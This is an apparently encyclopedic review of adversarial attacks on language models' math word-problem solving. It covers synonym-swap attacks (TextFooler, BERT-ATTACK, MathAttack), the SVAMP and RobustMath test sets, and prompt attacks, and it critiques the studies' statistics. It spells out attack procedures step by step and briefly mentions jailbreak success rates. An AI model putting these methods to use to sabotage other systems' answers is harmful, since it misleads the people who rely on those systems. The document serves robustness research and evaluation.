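# Adversarial attacks on the mathematical reasoning of language models, and the robustness tests built from them

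## Text attacks and math word problems before 2023

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine learning model's input, usually a small one, that makes the output wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early cases to 1988 and to the spam filters of 2004. The subject grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks. In an image, the change can be too faint for a person to see, but a reader can notice any change to text because the attacker has to replace, add or remove whole characters or words.

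Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict words by training on large amounts of text, and they can solve many math problems written in ordinary language. These problems are convenient for an attacker because the answer is a number, so a program can check whether the model got it right. The drawback is that changing one word of a problem may change the correct answer.

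### Terms

A math word problem is a short story in ordinary language that asks for a numerical answer. In *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (NLP is natural language processing), Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) give a typical example: Jack has 8 pens and Mary has 5. If Jack gives Mary 3 of his pens, how many does he have left? The answer is 8 − 3 = 5.

The victim model is the model whose answers an attack tries to make wrong. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can use them to compute which changes will do the most damage. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. (NIST reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and calls anything between that and black-box "gray-box".) NIST calls a black-box attack score-based if the attacker sees the model's confidence scores,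 and decision-based if the attacker sees only the final answer. Scores help the attacker a great deal because they show when a change has brought the model closer to an error, even if it hasn't made one yet.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce an output the attacker chose beforehand, such as 12 pens for Jack. An attack transfers if it was made against one model and also succeeds on another. Black-box attackers can therefore train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and use the results on the target model. Most text attacks tailor their changes to a single input, but a trigger is a fixed piece of text meant to disrupt the model on any problem it is added to.

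An answer-preserving change keeps the correct answer the same. For example, the answer to the pen problem is still 5 if Jack's gift is mentioned before the 8 and the 5. If the question instead asks how many pens Mary has, the variant is answer-changing, and someone has to work out the new answer, 8. An attack needs answer-preserving changes because any model answer that differs from the original one is counted as an error.

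### Measuring an attack

Three numbers describe the result of an attack on a set of problems:

- clean accuracy = problems the model answers correctly in their unaltered form ÷ all problems
- attacked accuracy = problems the model still answers correctly after the attack ÷ all problems
- attack success rate = problems answered correctly at first and wrongly after the attack ÷ problems answered correctly at first

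The success rate equals (clean accuracy − attacked accuracy) ÷ clean accuracy. If a model solves 80 of 100 problems before the attack and 48 after it, clean accuracy is 80%, attacked accuracy is 48%, and the success rate is 32 ÷ 80 = 40%. The success rate excludes the 20 problems that the model failed from the start, but they still lower the attacked accuracy. Someone who looks only at the 48% could attribute all 52 errors to the attack, which caused 32.

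In *MathAttack*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) print a formula whose numerator counts every wrong answer after the attack, including answers to problems the model already got wrong before it. Taken literally, the formula would give 52 ÷ 80 = 65% in the example. Their published rates match the narrower definition to within half a percentage point, so the error is in the notation.

Comparing two accuracies can also hide changes that cancel out. If accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on 100 problems, five correct answers may have become wrong, or fifteen may have become wrong while ten wrong answers became correct. Counting prediction flips, which are problems whose result changes in either direction, distinguishes these cases.

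Then there is the number of tries. Suppose a model errs at random with probability p each time it answers. The chance that it answers correctly k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one error in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5%, the chance of at least one success rises to 23% after five tries and 64% after twenty, even though the attacker has learned nothing about the model's weaknesses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. A method that works on 1% of tries has about a 60% chance of working at least once in ninety.

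The formula holds for independent tries with a fixed p, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that requests of different difficulty need not follow it. For example, if the model never fails on half of the problems and fails 10% of the time on the other half, the average p is still 5%, but the average chance of at least one failure in twenty tries is 44%, not the 64% the formula gives. If a model always returns the same answer to the same text, repeating a query doesn't help an attacker at all. The formula is therefore better for warning about the effect of repeated tries than for correcting for it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) concludes that jailbreak success rates with different numbers of tries measure different things and can't be compared. An easy control for math problems is to give the model the unaltered problem as many times as the attack queries it and count the errors.

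### Attacks that swap words

Before large language models, the standard attacks on text replaced words with near-synonyms. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It is a score-based black-box attack on classifiers, which are models that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. The models it attacked included BERT, a Google language model that learns by predicting hidden words.

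TextFooler first ranks the words in a text by how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls when each is deleted. The attacker removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking. Starting with the top word, the attacker finds up to 50 possible replacements using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for words with similar meanings. The attacker discards candidates that have a different part of speech or change the meaning of the whole text too much, as scored by a separate sentence-similarity program, and tries each remaining candidate in the text. If any of them change the model's label, the attacker keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

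On IMDB film reviews, which averaged about 215 words, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, a success rate of 85%. It changed 6.1% of the words and needed 1,134 queries per review. A comparison by Jin and colleagues suggests that this success depended on the word ranking rather than luck. On a set of shorter reviews, BERT's accuracy fell to 11.5% when the ranking determined which words to change, but only to 68.3% when the same share of words was chosen at random. The altered IMDB reviews transferred poorly between models. BERT still correctly classified 87.9% of those that had fooled an older type of network.

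*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) follows the same two-stage plan with different tools. It ranks the words by masking each one instead of deleting it. To find substitutes, it feeds the whole sentence to BERT and takes the words that BERT rates most probable at the chosen position. These candidates depend on the surrounding sentence, unlike those from a fixed table of neighbours. On the IMDB reviews, the attack reduced accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, using 454 queries per review. Success rose with the number of candidates per word, as expected when the attack has more substitutes to try. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some candidates are antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it. BERT has trouble telling antonyms from synonyms because it learns by filling gaps in sentences, and both fit the same gaps.

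Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of a text. The average was 3.28, below the paper's minimum of 4 ("agree"). The researchers then tightened the similarity thresholds to match human judgement, added a grammar checker, and ran the same search again. The attack's success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%.

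Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the substitutes one by one. In a related attack based on the dictionary database WordNet, they found that only 20.2% of 26,600 swapped words were synonyms in the sense the sentence called for. Another 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense of the word, as when "recommend" in a film review becomes "urge". Word embeddings and BERT were worse sources, averaging less than one proper synonym among 30 candidates. That average is probably too low, since a good substitute counts as a failure if WordNet does not list it. Even so, the attacks owed much of their success to changes that a careful reader would reject. They remain in use, and *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests its defence against one of them, TextFooler.

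Replacing a word in a film review with a loose synonym usually leaves the verdict unchanged, but in other tasks it may change the correct answer. Jin and colleagues describe a case in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. If the premise describes a running kid in a red hat, it follows that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running. If the attack replaces "kid" with "girl" and the model changes its answer, the model is right, but the attack is wrongly counted as a success.

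Math word problems contain many such words. Replacing "gave" with "showed" in the pen problem keeps the sentence grammatical and the part of speech the same, but Jack now has 8 pens instead of 5. A model that answers 8 is correct, but a program that still uses the old answer will record a successful attack. Changing the numbers, the names, the order of events, or small words like "each", "more" and "left" can also change the answer. A similarity score for whole sentences is a poor safeguard against this error, because two problems can share nearly all their words and still require different calculations.

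### Math word problems in 2021

The first attacks in mathematics targeted small, specialised solvers, neural networks that read a problem and produced an equation for a program to evaluate. They were trained on datasets of one or two thousand elementary problems and seemed to do well. The best, Graph2Tree, scored 88.7% on MAWPS and 82.2% on ASDiv-A when Patel and colleagues tested it.

Patel and colleagues then removed the question from every test problem, leaving only the story. Graph2Tree still produced the expected answer 77.7% of the time on MAWPS and 64.4% on ASDiv-A, apparently because the stories were so regular that the question could be guessed. In a second experiment, a network with no access to word order scored 77.9% on MAWPS and 51.2% on ASDiv-A. It usually relied on a single word. When a problem described a man who delivers 3 letters at every house and visits 8 houses, the network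 relied on "every" and correctly multiplied. When the problem instead gave 24 letters in all and asked for the number of houses, it multiplied again and got 72, although the problem called for division. Patel and colleagues claim only that a model this crude can score well, not that every solver works this way, but that is enough to show a serious flaw in the data sets.

To remedy this, they built a new test set, SVAMP (Simple Variations on Arithmetic Math word Problems). Starting from 100 problems in ASDiv-A, they and their colleagues wrote 1,000 variations by hand. Many change the answer by altering the question or the facts. Others only reorder the story or add a distractor, a sentence that should not affect the answer, such as a remark that Dorothy has 50 pencils in a problem about Jack's pencils. They did not search for variations that would defeat a particular model, so SVAMP measures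 accuracy rather than an attack success rate. The best solver's accuracy was 43.8%. Graph2Tree solved 78.3% of the problems that contained two numbers but only 25.4% of those that contained three. With two numbers, a solver only has to pick an operation, but with three it often has to identify which number to leave out, which requires connecting the numbers to the things they count.

Kumar, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Math Word Problem Solvers*, went from a fixed test set to attacks. They rejected synonym swaps for math problems and worked with whole sentences instead, seeing only the equations that the solvers returned. Their first method, question reordering, moves the question to the front and joins it to the story with a phrase like "given that". Each problem gets one such rewrite, without any search. Their second method, sentence paraphrasing,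 uses a language model to produce up to seven versions of every sentence. A filter discards versions in which a number no longer belongs to the same subject and thing, and the attacker tries combinations of the rest until the solver returns a wrong equation. These are the accuracies, in percent, that Kumar and colleagues report:

| Solver | Problem set | Unaltered | Question first | Paraphrased |
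|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | MAWPS | 53.0 | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| GTS | MAWPS | 82.6 | 32.3 | 22.7 |
| Graph2Tree | MAWPS | 83.7 | 35.6 | 25.5 |
| Seq2Seq | ASDiv-A | 54.5 | 17.5 | 13.2 |
| GTS | ASDiv-A | 71.4 | 30.5 | 21.2 |
| Graph2Tree | ASDiv-A | 77.4 | 33.5 | 23.8 |

The average loss is 42 to 43 points for reordering and 51 for paraphrasing. For Graph2Tree on MAWPS, the success rates are 57% and 70%, respectively. Reordering gets only one try per problem while paraphrasing gets many, so the higher figures for paraphrasing do not show that it is the harder test of understanding. With seven paraphrases and the original to choose from for each sentence, a three-sentence problem has up to 8³ = 512 versions, and the attack succeeds if the model fails on any of them.

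Some of the paraphrases are also broken. Human judges found that about 86% of the altered problems still led to the original equation. In one that did not, a problem about a vase, the paraphrase changed 5 carnations and 5 roses to "5 and 5 roses". Kumar and colleagues removed the bad cases they found, and even if all of them had stayed in, they would explain only about a seventh of the errors. However, the examples they selected as valid include a problem about a teacher's worksheets that does not count as a successful attack by the usual definition, because the solver's equation was already wrong before the paraphrase (7 + 3 − 4 instead of 7 − 3 + 4) and did not change after it.

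Both papers attribute the failures to shallow cues, meaning regularities in the wording that go with an operation without determining it. Patel and colleagues have the better evidence, since a solver that answers without seeing the question cannot be relying on it. The solvers that Kumar and colleagues attacked may instead have failed on reordered problems because they had learned from problems that normally end with the question, and a question at the front was unfamiliar. When Kumar and colleagues added altered problems to the training data, Graph2Tree's accuracy on MAWPS rose from 35.6% to 54.9% under reordering and from 25.5% to 42.3% under paraphrasing. Unfamiliar wording therefore explains part of the loss, though a good deal of it remained after training.

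The best large language models now solve nearly all of SVAMP. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reviewed 300 of its problems and found 27 too badly written to keep and 3 with a wrong recorded answer. One of the three states that there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the recorded answer was 2. Answer-changing variants always carry this risk, because whoever writes them also has to solve them. On the 273 problems that were kept, the best models of early 2025 made at most one error. Faults in a tenth of the problems cannot explain a score of 43.8% in 2021, but they accounted for about three quarters of the 2025 models' apparent errors on the uncorrected problems.

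In 2023, Zhou and colleagues observed that ChatGPT could solve SVAMP well and that the rule-based rewrites of 2021 no longer worked on large language models. Their attack, MathAttack, went back to swapping single words, this time without changing numbers or names.

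## MathAttack, 2023: changing words while numbers and names stay fixed

Zhou and colleagues chose to swap words in MathAttack because, they argue, rewriting a whole sentence tends to disrupt a problem's logic and misspelling a word can distort its meaning. Some swaps are risky too, so the attack does not change the riskiest words. MathAttack alters the problem itself, whereas earlier attacks on large language models had mostly altered the instruction or the worked examples that come before it.

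### The method

Zhou and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as an optimisation with two conditions. Let x be the original problem and x′ an altered version. The model's answer is f(x), the mathematical logic of the problem is L(x), and G(x, x′) measures how similar the two texts are in meaning. For a problem that the model first answers correctly, the attacker looks for

x* = the x′ with the largest G(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and L(x′) = L(x)

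x* is the rewording closest to the original that keeps the logic and still makes the model answer wrongly. The search only approximates this. No program computes L, so the search bans changes to certain words instead of checking that the logic stays the same. It also stops at the first wrong answer it finds, even if a closer rewording would have worked.

It runs as follows:

1. spaCy, an open-source language-processing program, marks the "logical entities" in the problem. These are role entities (people), number entities (quantities such as $140, and cardinal and ordinal numbers) and scenario entities (times and places).
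2. The attacker freezes all the marked words, which means that no later step may change them.
3. The attacker masks each remaining word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct answer falls. The score of word i is a(i) = P(correct answer to x) − P(correct answer to x with word i masked).
4. Starting with the highest-scoring word, the attacker lists its synonyms and tries them one at a time, the most similar first.
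5. If the model's answer changes, the attack has succeeded and stops. If the answer stays the same but its probability falls, the attacker keeps the synonym and tries the next one from there. Otherwise the attacker drops the synonym. When the list runs out, the search moves to the next word.

The attacker keeps a synonym only if it lowers the probability further than the last one kept. If none of a word's synonyms changes the answer, the word is therefore replaced with the synonym that lowered the probability most, as in TextFooler. MathAttack takes its masking and its measure of word similarity from BERT-ATTACK, so its new parts are the recognition and the freezing.

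Freezing blocks the crudest errors, such as turning 140 into another number. But it doesn't cover verbs or small words like "each", so the attacker could still replace "gave" with "showed" in the problem about Jack's pens. Zhou and colleagues therefore checked every attacked problem by hand and counted the attack as failed if the problem's logic had changed. They don't report how many attacks they rejected for this reason.

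### One word, and an answer of 40 instead of 25

The main example in MathAttack is a problem about a class of 50 students. Ten like to bake, five like to play basketball, and the rest like either video games or music. The number who like music is twice the number who prefer basketball. The question is how many like video games. Ten like music, so the answer is 50 − 10 − 5 − 10 = 25.

ChatGPT used x for the unknown number, calculated that 10 students like music, and wrote that x + 10 students like one or the other. It then wrote 10 + 5 + x + 10 = 50 and got 25. After the attack changed "class" to "group", ChatGPT followed the same steps up to x + 10, but then left out the 15 students who bake or play basketball, so it wrote x + 10 = 50 and got 40. The word "class" wasn't frozen because it names no person, number, time or place, and changing it to "group" doesn't affect the calculation.

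The appendix to the September 2023 preprint by Zhou and colleagues has three more cases. In one, Cody wins 49 tickets at an arcade, spends 25 and wins 6 more. With "arcade" changed to "game", ChatGPT correctly computed 49 − 25 + 6 = 30, but then added the 6 again to get 36. In another, about carrots from Chloe's garden, "picked" was changed to "selected". ChatGPT reached the correct total of 45, but then added 42 carrots a second time. The third problem, about the ages of Brett and his sister, differs from the original only in punctuation and spacing, with a semicolon in place of a full stop. This time ChatGPT misread the relation between the ages and gave 6 instead of 38.

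ChatGPT made two of these four errors after it had already found the right answer, so it probably had not misunderstood the problems. These two errors look more like slips in a long written calculation, and almost any change to the text might have triggered them.

### Design and main results

Zhou and colleagues used two sets of elementary problems, GSM8K and MultiArith. They removed every GSM8K problem that needs more than three steps, then randomly selected half of the rest, which gave them 307 problems. They also drew 150 problems at random from MultiArith. They kept the samples small partly because the attack needed about 100 queries per problem on average.

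The victims were two Google models, Flan-T5-large and Flan-T5-xl, with 760 million and 3 billion weights; ChatGLM2 from Tsinghua University, with 6 billion; and ChatGPT in its gpt-3.5-turbo version. Each model faced the attack twice: once with the bare problem (a "zero-shot" prompt) and once after four worked examples with step-by-step solutions (a "few-shot" prompt). The attack never changed the examples. These are the results in percent, where "success" is the attack success rate:

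| Model | Worked examples | GSM8K clean | GSM8K attacked | GSM8K success | MultiArith clean | MultiArith attacked | MultiArith success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | none | 18.24 | 2.28 | 87.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| Flan-T5-xl | none | 21.17 | 3.58 | 83.08 | 7.33 | 0.67 | 90.90 |
| ChatGLM2 | none | 54.40 | 23.78 | 56.29 | 71.33 | 20.67 | 71.03 |
| ChatGPT | none | 84.69 | 49.54 | 41.15 | 98.67 | 60.00 | 39.19 |
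| Flan-T5-large | four | 22.15 | 10.42 | 52.94 | 5.33 | 0.67 | 87.50 |
| Flan-T5-xl | four | 32.35 | 17.59 | 45.45 | 10.67 | 2.67 | 75.00 |
| ChatGLM2 | four | 64.82 | 22.80 | 64.82 | 37.33 | 7.33 | 80.36 |
| ChatGPT | four | 88.27 | 70.68 | 19.93 | 98.00 | 77.33 | 21.09 |

Nearly all of these figures correspond to whole numbers of problems. ChatGPT without examples solved 260 of the 307 GSM8K problems, and the attack succeeded on 107 of them, or 41.15%. That leaves 153 correct answers and an attacked accuracy of 49.84%, so the printed 49.54 is probably a misprint. The 32.35 for Flan-T5-xl should probably be 32.25, or 99 of 307. ChatGLM2's repeated 64.82 is a coincidence rather than a copying error, since the model solved 199 of 307 problems and the attack succeeded on 129 of those 199. Some of the rates are based on very few problems. Flan-T5-large's 100% on MultiArith, for example, means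 that the attack succeeded on all three problems the model had solved.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that more capable models are harder to attack. The attack's success rates support this, except that ChatGLM2 did worse against the attack when it was given examples. ChatGPT lost more GSM8K problems to the attack than Flan-T5-large did (107 versus 49), but Flan-T5-large solved only 18% of the problems and so had few correct answers to lose. Some of those answers were probably correct by luck, and such answers rarely survive a rewording.

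The study lacks a control that would show how many of the attack's successes are due to chance rather than its search method. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0, so asking the original question 100 times would reveal little. A better control would be to try 100 harmless rewordings chosen at random. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a wrong answer, the model would get at least one wrong answer on 1 − 0.995^100 = 39% of the problems, which is about the attack's success rate against ChatGPT. The real number of chances is lower, because the masked texts use up some of the queries and don't count as successes, and errors on similar texts aren't independent. Still, a 40% success rate after that many queries is compatible with a model that almost always answers any one rewording correctly.

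*MathAttack* also doesn't test the attack without freezing the numbers and names, so it doesn't show how much freezing them lowers the success rate. *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a success rate of 55.98% for plain BERT-ATTACK against ChatGPT on GSM8K, but it used a different sample of problems, so the difference between its rate and *MathAttack*'s can't be attributed to freezing.

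### How did the attack get probabilities from ChatGPT?

Steps 3 and 5 require the probability of the correct answer. An attacker can download the weights of the other three models and compute it, but ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the chat interface began returning probabilities for tokens (words or parts of words) on 15 December 2023, three months after the preprint reported the ChatGPT results. In the forum thread *Logprobs are missing from the Chat endpoints*, developers asked OpenAI to add them and pointed out that the older Completions interface supplied them, including for a related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Zhou and colleagues name gpt-3.5-turbo and don't explain how they obtained the probabilities.

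Even with token probabilities, an attacker would have to estimate the probability of ChatGPT's final answer. A film-review classifier gives one probability for "positive" and one for "negative", but ChatGPT writes out a solution, so the probability that it ends at 25 is the sum of the probabilities of all solutions that end there. The paper doesn't define how to estimate this sum.

Zhou and colleagues say on their code page that they built MathAttack into OpenAttack, an open-source collection of text attacks. OpenAttack's version of BERT-ATTACK uses probabilities from the victim model, and a user who connects a new model writes the function that supplies them, as in OpenAttack's *Customized Victim Model*. The simplest such function would return 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. MathAttack would then lose most of its guidance. Every word that could be masked without causing an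 error would score 0, and step 5 would keep only changes that had already succeeded, so the attack would amount to trying single synonyms until one worked.

Several published examples differ from the original by one word, but others contain two or three changes. If the program followed the printed rule, this suggests that the score wasn't limited to 0 or 1. But the program may not have followed the rule. OpenAttack's code writes each candidate directly into the working text and doesn't restore the original word if no candidate lowers the probability. If MathAttack inherited this behaviour, useless changes would accumulate whatever the score was.

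The success rates don't depend on whether the attack locates the words that matter most, since a wrong final number is wrong however the attacker chose which words to change. But the claim that the attack locates those words remains unsupported for ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare their word ranking with a random order, a test that Jin and colleagues ran for TextFooler.

### Transfer between models

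To test whether attacks on model A transfer to model B, Zhou and colleagues took problems that B had solved in their original form, gave B the versions made by attacking A, and measured the share that B got wrong. Flan-T5-large got 94.44% of the versions made against ChatGPT wrong, and Flan-T5-xl got 89.47% wrong. ChatGPT got only 6.25% of the versions made against Flan-T5-large wrong, and 6.67% of those made against Flan-T5-xl. They conclude that attacks on strong models transfer to weak ones, but not the reverse.

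MathAttack does not report the sample sizes. The four percentages match fractions as small as 17/18, 17/19, 1/16 and 1/15, and the first two samples probably were that small. The attack made ChatGPT fail on 107 GSM8K problems. Flan-T5-large solves 18% of GSM8K problems, so it would have solved about 20 of the 107, and Flan-T5-xl about 23. The other two percentages could also come from larger samples, as 3/48 and 3/45. With 17 of 18, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to almost 100%. The gap between 94% and 6% is too large for that uncertainty to explain, but the samples are too small for the decimal places to be meaningful.

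The explanation for the gap is less certain than the gap itself. The attack aimed directly at Flan-T5-large succeeded on 87.50% of its GSM8K problems, less than the 94.44% for texts written to fool ChatGPT. An attack tailored to a model should do better than one written for another model. The two rates come from different, small sets of problems, so the difference may be noise, but it suggests that the ChatGPT texts didn't exploit a weakness shared by the two models. Flan-T5-large may lose most of its correct answers whenever the wording changes. Random rewordings would also have tested this.

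Zhou and colleagues also tested whether altered problems that fooled ChatGPT under one prompt would fool it under the other. Of those that fooled it with worked examples (few-shot), 45.24% also fooled it without them (zero-shot), while only 20.56% of those that fooled it zero-shot also fooled it few-shot. These percentages match 19/42 and 22/107, large enough samples to make the difference credible. Their conclusion that the zero-shot versions "can not transfer" to the few-shot prompt is too strong, since about a fifth of them did.

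### Harder problems, or longer ones?

Against ChatGPT with no worked examples, MathAttack succeeded more often on problems with three solution steps than on those with two. Its success rate also rose with the length of the problem text and how many numbers the text contained. Zhou and colleagues infer that complex problems are more vulnerable.

That may be true, but a longer problem also has more words to swap, which gives the attacker more tries. If each try had a 0.5% chance of causing a wrong answer, the attack would succeed on 22% of problems with 50 tries and 39% with 100, even if all the problems were equally difficult. Problems with more steps and more numbers also tend to be longer, so the three trends aren't independent evidence. To separate difficulty from length, a test would have to allow the same number of tries on every problem. The two data sets also offer little support for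 the trend. MultiArith was much easier for ChatGPT than the GSM8K sample (98.67% correct against 84.69%), yet the attack succeeded almost equally often on both.

### Attacked problems as worked examples

Four ordinary worked examples cut the attack's success rate against ChatGPT from 41.15% to 19.93% on GSM8K, and from 39.19% to 21.09% on MultiArith. This is the largest protective effect in the study, and the samples are big enough to rule out chance. The examples show the model how to lay out its solution, which may be enough to prevent slips like Cody's extra 6 tickets.

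Zhou and colleagues then replaced the four examples with attacked versions of the same problems, together with correct solutions. The attack's success rate fell further, to 14.07% on GSM8K and 16.33% on MultiArith, while accuracy on the unattacked problems barely changed, at 87.95% and 98.00%. They attribute the drop to the model seeing disturbed problems solved correctly and learning to ignore small disturbances.

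The attack succeeded on 54 of 271 problems when the prompt contained ordinary examples and on 38 of 270 when it contained attacked ones. If the two prompts were equally robust, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. Adding MultiArith lowers that to about 4%, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. Zhou and colleagues also compared only one set of four examples with one altered set, and any change to the examples might move the rate by a few points in either direction. The proposed mechanism is also puzzling, because an example about a "group" of students looks normal and nothing in it indicates that the original said "class". Testing several sets of examples, each in an ordinary and an attacked version, would show whether the benefit is real.

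### RobustMath

Zhou and colleagues also turned the attack into a fixed test set. They attacked ChatGPT on problems from GSM8K and MultiArith, checked the results by hand, removed those with altered logic, and kept 300 items under the name RobustMath. They then tested the three other models, as well as Flan-T5-xl-F, a version of Flan-T5-xl with further training on 200,000 math word problems. The table gives accuracy in percent and the loss in percentage points:

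| Model | Originals, no examples | RobustMath, no examples | Loss, no examples | Originals, four examples | RobustMath, four examples | Loss, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 10.75 | 4.67 | 6.08 | 13.08 | 10.67 | 2.41 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 17.76 | 6.00 | 11.76 | 26.17 | 20.33 | 5.84 |
| Flan-T5-xl-F | 16.36 | 12.33 | 4.03 | 10.19 | 9.33 | 0.86 |
| ChatGLM2 | 47.08 | 36.67 | 10.41 | 54.67 | 33.67 | 21.00 |

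Every model did worse on RobustMath than on the originals. Without examples, the extra training raised Flan-T5-xl's score on the altered problems from 6.00% to 12.33%, while its score on the originals fell slightly. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that such training improves robustness. They also stress that no model exceeded 37% without examples, but these low scores reflect the models' weakness at math more than the attack's strength. ChatGLM2 failed more than half of the originals, so the rewording can account for only about 10 points of its 63% error rate on RobustMath.

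The scores on the original problems and on RobustMath seem to cover different numbers of problems. All the RobustMath scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 300. Six of the eight scores on the originals match a whole number out of 214, and only one matches a whole number out of 300. Perhaps some originals produced more than one RobustMath item, for instance because ChatGPT failed different rewordings under different prompts. If so, those problems count once among the originals but several times in RobustMath, and rewording alone doesn't explain the drop in scores.

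The scores are also hard to reconcile with the transfer rates. If texts made against ChatGPT turned 94% of Flan-T5-large's correct answers into wrong ones, its accuracy should have fallen from 10.75% on the originals to less than 1% on RobustMath, but it scored 4.67%. Either the true transfer rate is lower, or most of its correct answers on RobustMath were to problems it had previously got wrong.

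RobustMath contains only items that ChatGPT failed, so the set is unsuitable for comparing ChatGPT with other models, and Zhou and colleagues sensibly leave ChatGPT out of the table. The items also reflect the weak points of one version of one model, and another model may have quite different ones.

The preprint prints eight altered items beside their originals, and their quality varies. Some changes are odd but harmless, such as a teacher with worksheets to grade becoming a "person" and a plane that flies 1,200 miles in three hours becoming a helicopter. Others damage the text. Stetson "did a bet" with Alec, "new school," becomes "new class)", and "Farmer brown's farm" becomes ". brown 's farm". Freezing was supposed to protect references to people, but it apparently didn't cover the word "Farmer". In another item, "Jack had $100" becomes "Jack got $100", and Sophia then gives him a fifth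 of her $100. The expected answer is still $120, though a careful reader could object that Jack may already have had some money.

A model may fail on such an item because of a stray bracket rather than a synonym. The sentence-similarity scores, which average 87% to 96% in the main experiments, don't distinguish between the two causes. Zhou and colleagues cite these scores as a sign that the logic is intact, but only their manual check can support that claim.

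The eight items and the three extra ChatGPT cases appear only in the preprint. The version that Zhou and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2024 has the same tables but no appendices, so its only example is the tidy change from "class" to "group". It also replaces most references to the "security" of language models with "robustness", which better describes errors in schoolbook arithmetic. It adds a note that the transfer tests between models and the complexity analysis used no worked examples, and it links to the code and data.

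### Newer models

Newer models have long since superseded all four victim models. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS (120B) solved 94.25% of 2,000 GSM8K problems and 98.83% of the 600 MultiArith problems. Flan-T5-large had solved 18.24% of its GSM8K sample and 2.00% of its MultiArith sample, even though Zhou and colleagues had removed the harder GSM8K problems.

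Nobody seems to have published a run of MathAttack or RobustMath on a recent model. The survey *Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) repeats the three main findings, on transfer, complexity and attacked examples, without testing them again. These findings therefore rest on one set of experiments from 2023.

The closest successor is *MSCR* (2025), which also changes single words but doesn't keep any of them fixed. For each word, it collects possible replacements from the victim model's own embeddings, WordNet and BERT's predictions, and tries them one by one until the model answers wrongly. The search uses only the model's final answers, not its probabilities. A commercial language model, rather than a person, then confirms that the answer is wrong. On GSM8K, the attack lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-27b-it, an open Google model, from 98.10% to 77.79%. The altered problems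 produced against Gemma also lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 from 97.41% to 81.53%, and that of GPT-4o from 96.28% to 79.07%.

o3, a strong reasoning model, lost 16 points after a one-word change to the problems. That was more than three quarters of the loss for Gemma, the model the attack had searched against, although o3 saw only the finished texts. Gemma's chance errors shouldn't carry over to o3 at anything like that rate, and in MathAttack only about 6% of the texts made against weak models fooled ChatGPT. A likelier explanation is that many of the altered problems had become ambiguous or had a new correct answer, so o3 was marked wrong for solving the problem as written. The candidate replacement words could even include antonyms. Less of the loss carried over on MATH500, a set of harder problems, where Gemma lost 17 points and o3 lost 6.8.

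In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026) replace fixed lists of synonyms with a program that rewrites a problem, checks that its meaning is intact, and repeats until the model under test fails. RobustMath is a fixed set, so once it is public, its problems can end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test. The program avoids this weakness by producing new variants for each model.

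## Benchmarks built from altered problems, 2023 to 2024

RobustMath's problems came from a search for alterations that made a single model, ChatGPT, fail. Most other robustness tests from 2023 and 2024 also altered known problems, but their builders chose the alterations in advance and gave every model the same items, which makes the scores comparable. PromptBench was an exception and used attack programs.

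### Altering the instruction

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) altered only the instruction given to a language model, such as a request to solve a math problem, and not the problem that followed it. The benchmark was first called PromptBench, and the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) uses that name, but the name now belongs to a broader library of evaluation tools, *PromptBench* (2023).

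Let P be the instruction, x a problem, y its correct answer and δ the alteration. The attacker looks for the δ that makes

Σ loss(f(P + δ, x), y)

as large as possible. The sum covers all problems in a data set, and the loss is a number that grows as the model's response gets further from the correct answer. One altered instruction has to disturb the model on many problems at once, so it works much like a trigger. The correct answers stay valid because the problems don't change. The instruction itself may become garbled, but in a human study at least 85% of participants found the altered instructions acceptable.

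Zhu and colleagues used seven attacks. Two introduce typos, and two are the word-swapping attacks TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK. Another two append either random strings or phrases like "and true is true", and the last uses instructions translated into English from six other languages. The total was 4,788 altered instructions for 13 data sets, including one with 160 math problems. (The formula printed for this total gives 3,444, because it contains a superfluous factor of 3.)

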